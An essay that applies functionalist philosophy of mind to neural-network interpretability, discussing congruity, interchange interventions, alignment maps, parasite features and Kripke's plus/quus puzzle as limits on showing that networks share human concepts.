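To compare the networks, Sun and Toneva start from a principle: two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate equivalence from samples, with a measure they call congruity. For networks A and B, it works like this:

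1. Make a variant of A that has the same algorithm as A.
2. Check whether A's activations are at least as similar to the variant's as to B's. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear map can turn each into a good approximation of the other.
3. Do the same starting from B, and repeat many times.

If A and B have the same algorithm, the variant has no advantage over B, and each should be the closer match about half the time. If the algorithms differ, the variant should usually be closer. Let p be the share of rounds in which A's variant is closer to A than B is, and q the corresponding share for B. Then

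congruity = 1 − |p + q − 1|.

The score is 1 if both shares are one half and 0 if the variants are always closer.

Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. If p and q are equal, these scores mean that the variant was closer in about 79% and more than 99% of rounds, respectively. The measure therefore separates sorting from counting far more sharply than it separates the sorting algorithms from one another. Block expected this kind of graded similarity to replace a yes-or-no notion of sameness.

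Sun and Toneva also tested congruity on language models that were not built to follow a particular algorithm. The models had to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that two of OpenAI's GPT-2 models do this with one arrangement of components, and that Pythia models of every size, from the research group EleutherAI, use another. Consistent with those studies, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the pairings between families scored higher than expected, for reasons that remain unclear. This is weaker evidence than the permutation result because models in one family also share their training data and basic design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use.

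### Why someone has to choose the level

The problem of grain also appears in Sun and Toneva's proof that any two networks that give the same answers count as having equivalent algorithms, unless researchers fix a level of detail in advance. One part of the proof describes each network with only an input variable and an output variable, so networks that give the same answers have the same description. Another part constructs a third network that runs the first two side by side and averages their answers. Both originals are then correct simple models of the third network, even if one sorts and the other counts.

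The opposite extreme, accepting only the whole network as a description of the network, is no more useful. Two networks would then have equivalent algorithms only if they had exactly the same weights.

In practice, the level depends on what Sun and Toneva allow to change in the variants. In the permutation experiment, the variants kept every step of the original program. If they could also have used a different check after sorting, the four sorting algorithms would presumably have counted as one. Nothing in the networks requires either choice.

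### Do a sorter and a counter share PERMUTATION?

A good reason to think such networks share a concept is that people share concepts while using different methods. Suppose two people want to know whether a pile of 52 playing cards is a full pack. One lays the cards out in order and the other looks for duplicates. They are asking the same question, and if they get different answers, one of them has made a mistake. Either could switch to the other's method and still be asking that question. So the method seems to be part of a person's conception of a full pack, which can vary between people who share the concept. Putnam came to a similar view of mental states in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later argued against functionalism on the grounds that systems in different computational states can be in the same mental state.

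A defender of the sufficiency thesis can agree with all of this, since the thesis allows states with different roles to express the same concept. A congruity of 0.01 is therefore evidence that two networks work differently, but not that their concepts differ.

The case against a shared concept is that the networks would disagree about some lists. A list of the numbers from 1 to 9 and 11 has no repeats, so the algorithm that counts smaller numbers would accept it. The algorithm that sorts and subtracts would reject it because of the gap between 9 and 11. But the sorting algorithm, as Sun and Toneva describe it, would accept a list of ten 7s, since all the differences are 0. So the counter's final state might be better described as NO REPEATS, and the sorter's as EVENLY SPACED. Both descriptions agree with PERMUTATION on almost every list the networks can receive, but a person who has the concept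 PERMUTATION can see that neither of these two lists is a permutation.

Cao makes a related point against philosophers who argue that problem solving must be multiply realizable because an answer is the same whether it appears on a screen or someone speaks it. Cao replies that this shows only that the output can take many forms, not that different processes can be the same mental process. If giving the right answers were enough for having a concept, a table that listed all 3,628,800 permutations of ten numbers would have the concept too. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block says that functionalists accuse behaviourists of this kind of "liberalism", ascribing mental states to things that lack them.

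The comparison with the card players is convincing for people but does not apply well to these networks. Someone who looks for duplicates can usually explain why that is enough in a pile of 52, and would notice a joker in the pile. They can also use the result for other things, such as working out which card to replace. The networks only apply a method and produce an answer. The case that they share the concept would be much stronger if they were parts of larger systems that used the answer as people do.

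This suggests that a defender could include a great deal in the role of PERMUTATION about which lists would lead to the judgement and what follows from it, but very little about the steps in between. The card players would then share the concept, but the table would not. Testing whether two systems use the same algorithm would be too strict about those steps and could be too lenient about everything else.

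### Moving activity from one network to another

Congruity compares patterns of activity without testing what the activity does. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, compares two networks by moving activity between them. The method extends the search for a rotation that Geiger and colleagues used on the equality task, but finds a separate rotation for each network. The aim is to arrange both sets of activations so that the same dimensions do the same job. For two networks with layers of the same size, the swap is

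h₁(new) = Q₁⁻¹[(I − D) Q₁ h₁(base) + D Q₂ h₂(source)].

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the two networks, Q₁ and Q₂ are their rotations (with some rescaling), and D keeps the chosen dimensions and sets the rest to zero. The first network then continues from its new state. If the chosen dimensions play the same causal role in both networks, its answer should change as the source state implies. Grant trains the rotations on swaps in both directions between the networks and on swaps within each network. He then tests them on new swaps and reports the accuracy for the direction with the lowest accuracy.

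An older method, model stitching, translates the whole state of one network into a state of another. This is easier to do, but success is weaker evidence that the networks use the same algorithm. In Grant's comparison, stitching was almost perfect with only two dimensions, whereas the new method needed about four. Because stitching replaces the receiving network's entire state, it needs to find only one state that produces each answer and can ignore the variety of states the network normally goes through.

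In one of Grant's counting tasks, a network sees between 1 and 20 symbols, then a signal, and has to produce the same number of responses and stop. Recurrent networks, which update a running state after each symbol, successfully exchanged states with other recurrent networks that had started from different random settings. Exchanges between recurrent networks and transformers mostly failed, although both kinds solved the task more than 99.99% of the time. Recurrent networks keep the count in their running state, while transformers recompute it at each step from the earlier symbols, so changing a transformer's state at one step does not change the count it uses later.

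These networks had appeared more alike on two standard measures of correlation between activations than they did in the swaps. This is a reason to be cautious about congruity, which also relies on the similarity of activations. Sun and Toneva prove that similarity tracks equivalence within certain bounds, but they assume that the activations they compare capture the relevant parts of the computation.

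Even networks of the same type can represent numbers differently. Grant trained some recurrent networks to give the remainder after dividing the count by 4, and others to round the count to the nearest multiple of 3. After five symbols, a remainder network should respond once and a rounding network six times. Each network fitted a simple model with a single variable for number, but the number states transferred less well between tasks than within one. The swaps allowed for the different responses each task requires, so those responses do not explain the weaker transfer. One possible reason is that the remainder task does not require a network to distinguish 1 from 5, so its states may lack information that the rounding task needs.

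Labelling a variable "number" in both networks would hide this. On the view suggested above for PERMUTATION, the failed transfers matter if one network cannot draw a distinction that the other can, but much less if both draw the same distinctions in codes that a rotation cannot translate.

### Who supplies the human concept?

Researchers can record human brain activity, but they cannot copy a chosen part of a person's thought into a network, or the reverse, and observe the effect. So when they use interchange interventions to test whether a network has a human concept, they compare the network with an algorithm that a researcher wrote to represent the human.

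On the equality task, for example, the perfect score is evidence that the networks compute each pair's relation, but not that people do. A person might compare two pairs of shapes in some other way, and the score would be the same. To conclude that the network and the person have the same concept, we need separate evidence that the simple model describes the person.

In the permutation task, for example, a person's correct answers fit all six algorithms equally well. If a researcher chose sorting as the human method, every counting network would fail the test, even if most people look for repeats. People might instead tick off the numbers on a list from 1 to 10. Sun and Toneva call proposing candidate algorithms "highly ad hoc" and add that for complex tasks it is often unclear how to formulate any plausible candidates.

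Psychologists can narrow down which algorithm a person uses by studying response times and mistakes. If a list begins with two 4s, someone who looks for repeats should finish quickly because they can stop at the first match, while someone who sorts the whole list first would save no time. Evidence like this can rule out some algorithms, but it is much less direct than changing an internal state and observing the result.

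Grant proposes a way to compare a network with a system that researchers can record from but not alter. Swaps go only from the recorded system into the network. With these swaps alone, the rotation for the recorded system may fail for swaps in the other direction. So for each swap that researchers cannot carry out, the method searches the recordings for a state in which the system had the values the swap should produce. Training then pushes the calculated result of the swap towards that state.

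Grant tested this on two recurrent networks, treating one of them as if nobody could intervene on it. The method did better than stitching in the direction that training had left out, and about as well as the full method in the other direction. Grant could check the result by carrying out the swaps that training had left out. With a brain, checking the alignment would require stimulating neurons, for example with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified cells. Grant suggests recording first, then finding the rotations, and stimulating neurons only for the final check.

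The method also reintroduces the researcher's model of the task, because someone has to label the recordings to find a state with the right values. The system's own behaviour can supply the labels if the aim is to transfer everything that affects behaviour, but labels for one concept among many have to come from a model of the task. A researcher looking for SAME in a recording of a person's brain would first have to decide when the person was judging two things to be alike.

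## Networks that pass the test without using the concept

An interchange intervention depends on an alignment map, and the researcher chooses which maps to allow. Philosophers recognized the problem with such a choice long before researchers ran these experiments on neural networks. Early functionalists held that an object carries out a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that both go through matching changes. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this condition is too weak, because almost any object meets it for almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute an earlier version of this "triviality" argument to Ian Hinckfuss.

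### A rock that runs a program

Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B, while a rock warms in the sun. The warming makes the rock's physical state different every minute, so we can label its first four states r1 to r4. If we define "A" as "r1 or r3" and "B" as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A and B, just as the machine does. If the machine goes through A, A, B and A instead, we only have to change the definitions. With enough minutes, the same method works for a word processor, because it only requires the rock's states to be distinct.

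Chalmers answered that an object must do more than pass through a matching sequence of states to implement a computation. The computation's rules also cover what would happen from states and inputs that never occur, whereas the definitions for the rock cover only the minutes that went by. Chalmers also divides a computation's state into components, such as memory cells. Each component must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. A computer's memory cells meet this condition, but we have no reason to think a rock's parts do.

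A version of the triviality argument applies to interchange interventions, even though they seem to meet both of Chalmers's demands. The interventions give each variable of the simple model its own part of the network's state, and they create situations that would otherwise never arise.

### A map that does the network's work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task perfectly fits any network that solves the task, provided that the alignment map can be any one-to-one function. The proof rests on five assumptions:

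1. We could number the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs always put a layer into two different states.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some state of the layer leads to that answer without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
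5. The network solves the task.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two that produced the same state. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, although in practice these models seem able to produce every word.

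The idea of the proof is easiest to see in the equality task, where B1 stands for whether the first pair is alike and B2 for whether the second pair is. Suppose a layer contains only a scrambled copy of the four items and has compared nothing. We can still build a map that finds B1 there:

1. Number the inputs, and give the layer new coordinates, each of which has a different value for every input. Write the layer's state on input 7 as (7, 7) and its state on input 12 as (12, 12).
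2. Read B1 from the first coordinate. Its value identifies the input, and the input determines whether the first pair is alike.
3. Take input 7 as the base and input 12 as the source, and swap the first coordinate. The result is (12, 7).
4. Work out what the simple model predicts. If input 7 is (1, 1, 0, 1) and input 12 is (0, 1, 0, 0), then B1 from the source and B2 from the base are both 0, so the answer should be "match".
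5. No input produces (12, 7), so we can translate it back into any state of the layer that we have not used yet. Choose one that leads the remaining layers to answer "match".

We never run out of unused states. The combinations are countable because the inputs are, but a layer of neurons with real-valued activations has uncountably many states for each answer, since if a state leads to an answer without a tie, so do the states very close to it. The map therefore stays one-to-one, and every swap gives the predicted answer.

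Nothing in this layer compares the first two items. We compared them when we built the map, much as the computation attributed to the rock came from the definitions. Chalmers's requirements don't exclude this case, because B1 has its own coordinate and the result is correct in every hypothetical situation in the test.

### Perfect scores without training

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore repeated the search that Geiger and colleagues had run on the equality task, replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can be run backwards exactly. With rotations, the scores for the two relations had fallen to about chance by the third layer, but with the more flexible reversible networks they were nearly perfect in all three layers. So the conclusion that the relations are in the first layer and not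 the third holds only for rotations.

The flexible maps also worked on an untrained network with random weights, where the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the network can't solve the task. A high score is still possible because IIA counts only runs with a swap, and after a swap the map helps determine the state from which the network continues, so the map can learn the task instead of the network.

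The search failed for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first item and compares the items later. Scores stayed near 50% with all types of map. The flexible map reached 99% on a training set of 1,000 swaps, but no more than 55% on one of 1.28 million, apparently because it was too small to memorize so many. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the difficulty of finding such maps as a sign of how contrived they are. That is fair for this algorithm, but the maps for the two equality algorithms were not hard to find.

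Sutter, Minder and colleagues found a more striking result in language models. The flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% in untrained Pythia models of every size they used, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the drink. The simple model for this task has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it answers with the other name.

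Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. The largest model began to learn it around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage before that. The two smallest models never learned the task, and their scores were lower after full training than before any training, perhaps because their states had become harder for the map to tell apart. A researcher who relied only on these scores would conclude that training had made the small models worse at representing who gives what to whom.

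A further experiment separates the trained models from the untrained ones. In the main experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the largest model on names that the map had not been trained on, they found no map that worked for the untrained version. For the trained version, the flexible map was still perfect and a linear map did reasonably well. This suggests that the map for the untrained model had learned how particular names affect its random states, whereas the trained model processes new names the same way as those used to train the map.

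Building the map in the theorem's proof requires complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues call extreme overfitting. The proof does not show that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. Testing the map on new sentences is not enough, though, because the maps for untrained models passed such tests. The new inputs have to differ from the original ones in a way that memorization could not handle, and the researcher has to think of that difference in advance.

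### Would simpler maps solve the problem?

An obvious response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the success of linear maps tracked the model's own accuracy as it learned, as a measure of what the model has learned should. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this result suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a justification for the restriction.

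Some networks also store information in ways that linear maps don't capture. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. Each symbol has its own direction in the space of activations, and its position in the sequence determines the size of the activation along that direction. A search limited to linear maps could miss this information even though the network uses it. Researchers who allow every map will find every algorithm, but if they allow only linear maps, they may miss the one the network uses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow.

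Even with very simple maps, more than one algorithm can pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that A OR B is true and A AND B is false. Another checks for A without B, then for B without A, and accepts either. The network was small enough for the researchers to try every set of neurons, without rotating anything. They tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

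They then worked in the opposite direction, looking first for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, then for logical functions that would describe the neurons in each part. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent descriptions each. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect ways to locate an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer such ways.

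XOR is an unusually weak test. Its two inputs are each true or false, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source, ignoring the small amount of noise the researchers added, and many hypotheses can pass so few trials. A large network might also contain two algorithms in different neurons, in which case both descriptions would be right. But when both pass, the score is no reason to credit the network with a state for A OR B rather than a state for A without B.

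### Parasite features

Linear maps can also make a network seem to use a concept that it doesn't. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, continuing "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". They imagine adding one neuron that is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model gives exactly the same answers as before.

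A researcher now tests an absurd hypothesis: that the model uses a singular verb for a man and a plural verb for a woman. Let g be the value of the gender neuron and n the position of the model's state along the direction that controls the verb, with a plural verb whenever n is above 0. All the subjects are singular, so n is, say, −0.5 in every sentence. The researcher uses a rotation of 45°, so that one new coordinate is proportional to g + n and the other to g − n, and swaps only the first:

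| State | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, about a man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | singular |
| Source, about a woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | singular |
| Base, with g + n from the source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | plural |

The verb changes from singular to plural, as the hypothesis predicts. The swap has turned a difference in gender, which doesn't affect the model's choice of verb, into a difference in number, which does. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, with a steering direction, which changes the answer. The model doesn't connect these two directions.

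A rotation can transfer at most half of the difference between the two groups to the steering direction. Here the difference in g is 2, so the largest possible shift in n is 1. If n had been −1.5, no rotation would have been enough. A general linear map can also stretch and slant the axes, so it can produce a shift of any size.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups are far enough apart and compact enough. Let D be the smallest distance between the groups along the discriminative direction and W the greatest spread within either group. Let S be the furthest that any state may have to move along the steering direction to change the answer, and G the smallest distance between any state and the threshold for steering. If the map multiplies differences by k, it needs kD > S, so that swaps between groups change the answer, and kW < G, so that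 swaps within a group do not. Some k satisfies both if

G / W > S / D.

The directions may be at right angles and have nothing to do with each other. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models by training maps that rotate the whole state and then apply a general linear map to just two of its dimensions. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, swaps with these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Pure rotations also had some effect, but it was less consistent.

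This result is less worrying than it sounds, because the model's ordinary answers already refute the hypothesis, and no researcher would have proposed it. A swap between two copies of the same sentence about a woman changes nothing, so the verb stays singular where the hypothesis predicts a plural. A parasite feature is more dangerous when the model gives the answers the hypothesis predicts.

### Carrying the one

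Addition is one such case. To add 27 and 64, most people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, solves more than 99% of sums with two-digit numbers, so a researcher might reasonably look for a variable in the model that records whether there is a carry. If the researcher replaces that variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the model's answer to 27 + 64 should drop from 91 to 81.

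Rotations had failed to find the variable in this model, but the slightly more flexible maps found something that passed the test, with the best results at layer 20. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved the model's state across the plane formed by the two dimensions the map had picked out and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but moving the state along that diagonal did not change the answer, while moving it along the other raised or lowered the answer by ten. When they did the same for a real feature, the grammatical number of the subject in verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

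They also removed the two dimensions from the model's state. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. If all digits are equally likely, 45% of these sums involve a carry, so a model without carry information should make far more mistakes. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

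Another result casts further doubt on the carry feature. With the same kind of map, the presence of a carry could change the answer by amounts other than ten. No sensible method of addition does that, so the success with ten is weak evidence that the model carries in this way. The model may still have a real variable for the carry, perhaps in a form that linear maps cannot isolate.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues define a parasite feature as a link between causally independent directions, but they do not fully define independence. They give two signs of independence, which are that the directions concern unrelated features of the data or that they do not interact in the model's computation. Gender and verb number are unrelated in the sentences they used, but a carry and an increase of ten are closely related in arithmetic, so their conclusion about addition depends on the geometry and on the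 effect of removing the dimensions.

### When is an illusion an illusion?

An earlier dispute concerned a special case of this problem. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap combines two directions. One has no effect on later layers, and the other is dormant, meaning that it could change the answer but the network's activity along it normally stays the same whatever the input. They argued that the swap misrepresents how the network works, because neither direction alone carries information from the input to the answer.

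Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a swap may legitimately include something that later layers don't use. Suppose a network stores the same value in two neurons and later layers use only one of them. The network's representation of that value lies along the diagonal between the two neurons, so half of it has no effect. Swapping the diagonal is still a fair test because both neurons change together whenever the input changes. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group also argued that explanations found this way remain useful if they let researchers predict and control the network.

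The reply works for the two neurons but not for gender and verbs. In the two-neuron network, the value that later layers use already differs between the base and the source. In the gender example, n is −0.5 in both, and only the swap changes it. So a researcher can check whether the part of the state that affects the answer varies with the supposed concept when nobody intervenes. This check would need care in a large network, where many things vary together, but it doesn't depend on whether the swap includes something that doesn't affect the answer.

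### A circuit with no variable for B2

Even an exact re-description can raise doubts about whether a network uses a concept. In the re-described circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard, D1 represents whether the first pair is alike and D2 represents the final answer, but no variable represents whether the second pair is alike. The circuit still passes every interchange intervention if B1, the first pair's relation, is read as D1 and B2, the second pair's relation, is read as [D1 = D2].

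For example, on the base (1, 1, 0, 1), D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, which translates into B1 = 1 and B2 = 0. On the source (0, 1, 0, 0), both D1 and D2 are 0, so B1 = 0 and B2 = 1. Swapping in the source's B2 gives B1 = 1 and B2 = 1, which translates back into D1 = 1 and D2 = 1. C then copies D2 and gives 1, as the simple model predicts.

But to hold B2 at 1 for all inputs, the researcher has to make D2 copy D1 through a connection the original circuit doesn't have. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) use an almost identical example to study which re-descriptions are safe. They start with a network whose coordinates are already divided into blocks, one for each concept. Re-describing a block internally, or moving its coordinates to new positions, always preserves the link between blocks and concepts. Any re-description that does more will break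 the link for at least one simple model, though it may preserve the link for others.

This is a principled limit on the choice of maps. The result by Zaghw and colleagues means that researchers needn't worry about the coordinates inside a block, but it applies only after they have found the right blocks by some other means. The AND network, for example, stored its inputs after a rotation through 20°. If each neuron counts as a block, the rotation that recovers the two inputs mixes blocks, so the rule would not guarantee that the rotation is safe. Yet the researcher would never find the inputs without it.

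### Implementing without explaining

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the triviality theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the translation between them is very contrived, because the translation would give a researcher control over the network. It specifies what to change to set B2 to 1, what will happen afterwards, and how to change B2 without disturbing B1. On a view of causal explanation that requires only this kind of control, such a translation is sufficient.

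They deny, however, that every true statement about implementation is a good explanation. People rarely want to explain only a fixed list of answers, and also want to know how a system will behave on new inputs or after more training. If the child who compared shapes with faces uses the simple model, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed with arrows. A map that works only for the shapes and faces already tested gives no reason to expect that she will.

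The experiment with new names fits this account well. The map for the untrained Pythia model could be used to control its answers for familiar names, but didn't help predict its answers for new ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a language model's answers on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency. They expect the best restrictions to vary between tasks and between brains and artificial networks, and don't conclude that linear maps are always right.

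This separates implementation from explanation, but the sufficiency thesis still needs an account of when two states play the same role. If every implementation counted, an untrained network would share a role with a person who understands gifts, and the thesis would imply that the network has that person's concept of a gift. One remedy would be to allow only maps that respect what the states represent, but a functionalist cannot use it because the role was supposed to determine what they represent. Another would be to allow only maps that pick out natural properties, but that requires an independent account of naturalness.

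Functionalists can instead require more causal evidence. One fixed map must keep working on new kinds of input, removing the supposed state must make the network worse at the task, and the state must affect the answer when nobody intervenes. None of these requirements refers to content, so they don't assume what the thesis is meant to explain. They also give the right result in the clearest cases. The untrained model does not choose the right name without the help of a map, a subject's gender does not affect a verb's number, and Llama 3.1 8B adds almost as well without its supposed carry. In each case the network passed a test for a role that its state did not have, or probably did not have, which is evidence against the test but not against the sufficiency thesis.

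## Concepts that agree on every case tested

Researchers can expose a contrived alignment map by testing it on new kinds of input, but they can run only finitely many tests, so two concepts that agree on every case tested may still differ on the next one. Saul Kripke made this problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

### Plus and quus

Suppose that Ann has never added a number larger than 56. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains how Kripke's imaginary sceptic would challenge her. Perhaps Ann has always used "+" for a different function, quus:

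- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

If so, 5 is the answer that fits what she meant in the past. All the sums Ann has done fit both functions, so we can't tell from them which one she meant.

Ann might protest that she learned a general method. She adds two heaps of stones by putting them together and counting the result. Kripke's sceptic raises the same doubt about "count". Perhaps Ann has always meant "quount" by it, which is the same as counting except that the result is 5 if either heap had 57 or more stones.

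Even an observer who knew everything Ann had ever done or thought would have to explain which fact about her made it true that she meant plus, so the challenge is about more than evidence.

### What Ann would have answered

An obvious reply is that Ann would have answered 125 if asked earlier. On the dispositional view, to mean plus by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers when asked. Such a disposition is very close to a causal role, so Kripke's objections to the dispositional view threaten any theory on which role determines content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* groups these objections under finitude, systematic error and normativity.

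Ann's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. A version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers fits her dispositions as well as plus does. But meaning plus has no such limit. Boghossian (1989) writes in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that there are "literally no end of truths" about how someone who means plus ought to use the sign.

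People also make systematic errors. If Ben always forgets to carry, he is disposed to answer 81 when asked for 27 + 64. The dispositional view seems to imply that Ben means some other function and computes it perfectly, but we would normally say that he means addition and gets it wrong.

The objection from normativity is that a disposition concerns what Ann will answer, while the meaning of "+" concerns what she should answer. If she means plus, 125 is correct even when she is tired and would answer 115. Kripke doubts that any description of what she would do could explain this.

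Later defenders of dispositions appeal to ideal conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, although it won't dissolve in water already saturated with salt. Similarly, Ann could be disposed to add two enormous numbers although she won't live long enough to do it, and Ben could be disposed to answer 91 although a bad habit interferes. As with other attempts to idealize errors away, it is hard to describe the ideal conditions without assuming that Ann means plus. And if those conditions include a vastly larger brain and a life of a billion years, nobody knows what she would answer.

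The steps of the calculation matter as well as the answer. To add long numbers on paper, Ann needs to know what to write for each pair of digits, with or without a carry. That makes only 200 cases, and she could demonstrate them all in an afternoon. Repeating these steps gives the sum of two numbers of any length. Someone computing quus would also have to check whether either number is 57 or more, and Ann makes no such check. This defence excludes the original version of quus, although the sceptic can still ask what makes it true that she would repeat the same steps in the billionth column. It is also a good reason to examine how a system reaches its answers instead of only collecting them.

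Even if the finitude objection succeeds, it doesn't give an example of two thinkers whose states play the same role but who have different concepts. Suppose Ann and Cara have exactly the same dispositions. If nothing in those dispositions makes "+" mean plus, that is true of both, and we have no reason to think that one means plus and the other quus. A defender of the sufficiency thesis could therefore insist that they mean the same thing. But the defender couldn't use the role alone to explain what they mean, which is awkward for a theory that was supposed to explain content.

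The normativity objection is a more serious problem for the thesis. If what Ann should answer depends on something besides her dispositions, such as the practice of the people who taught her, then Ann and Cara could have the same dispositions but mean different things.

### A billion swaps that fit both

Interchange interventions are better evidence than a record like Ann's, but a researcher still computes IIA from a finite number of swaps, on inputs from a chosen range.

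Suppose a network receives three numbers, x, y and z, and answers with their total. In the test inputs, x and y run from 0 to 56 and z runs from 0 to 9. A researcher has three hypotheses about an internal state: that it holds x + y, that it holds x quus y, or that it holds y + z. In each case, the network then adds the number that is left. All three hypotheses predict the right answer to every test input. They make these predictions about the base (3, 4, 9) after a swap:

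| Source | State holds x + y | State holds x quus y | State holds y + z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 30, 1), inside the range | 50 + 9 = 59 | 50 + 9 = 59 | 3 + 31 = 34 |
| (68, 57, 1), outside the range | 125 + 9 = 134 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 3 + 58 = 61 |

The swap inside the range can distinguish x + y from y + z, which the network's ordinary answers could not do. But no swap inside the range can distinguish x + y from x quus y, because the copied value always comes from two numbers below 57. There are 32,490 possible test inputs and about 1.06 billion pairs of base and source. If the network stores x + y, a researcher who ran every pair would find an IIA of 1.00 for both hypotheses, although a single swap from outside the range would distinguish them.

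Quus is artificial, but a network could easily depart from addition in a less artificial way. Two numbers below 57 never add up to more than 112, so a state that rises with x + y and levels off at 112 would pass the same billion swaps.

If 10,000 swaps chosen at random from a range of inputs all succeed, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 swaps within that range would fail. But no number of successes supports a similar conclusion about inputs outside that range.

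If a test fails to distinguish x + y from x quus y, that is a limit of the test and not a counterexample to the sufficiency thesis. The states for the two functions would produce different outputs when given 68 and 57 together, so they don't play the same causal role.

### Predicting answers to new questions

If a simple variable and a contrived one fit every swap so far, a researcher needs a reason to prefer the simple one. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that an algorithm belongs in an explanation if it predicts what the system will do with new kinds of input. If the child who compared shapes with faces failed when arrows replaced the faces, they would conclude that the first test had not measured the ability in question, and that her state for "alike" represented sameness only within a limited domain, if at all.

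Simple algorithms often predict well, perhaps because the principles that let people describe a task briefly are the same ones that an effective learner uses to solve it. Kripke rejected simplicity as an answer to his sceptic, who doubts that there is any fact for the simplest hypothesis to be about. This objection has less force against a researcher who wants to predict a network's answers, because there is a fact about how the network would answer 68 + 57, whatever its states mean, and the researcher can find it out.

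Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that a representation's causal role is not enough to explain unobserved behaviour, because how the system learns also matters. A functionalist could respond by including learning in the causal role, but establishing that role would then require much more evidence than swapping internal states in a trained network provides.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether internal variables really do help with prediction. They used five tasks and a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. In one task, the model had to judge whether the price of an item lay between two amounts. The simple model has one variable for whether the price is above the lower amount and another for whether it is below the upper amount. Their main method works like this:

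1. Find the variables with distributed alignment search, using 10,000 of the roughly one million pairs that can be made from questions the model answered correctly.
2. Give the model a new question, perhaps with a different currency symbol, and record its answer.
3. Copy the value of a variable from that run into runs on several questions that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. Check how often the results match what the simple model predicts. The more often they match, the more likely it is that the answer to the new question is correct.

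Huang and colleagues compared this with two other ways of predicting whether an answer is correct. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other uses a classifier, a small program trained to recognize correct answers from the model's state at the end of the question. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.50.

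| Method, on the price task | Usual questions | New currency symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability (best version) | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| Classifier | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Swaps | 0.907 | 0.856 |

Of the three, the classifier did best on the usual questions and worst after the change. It presumably relied on something that correlated with correct answers only in the original range.

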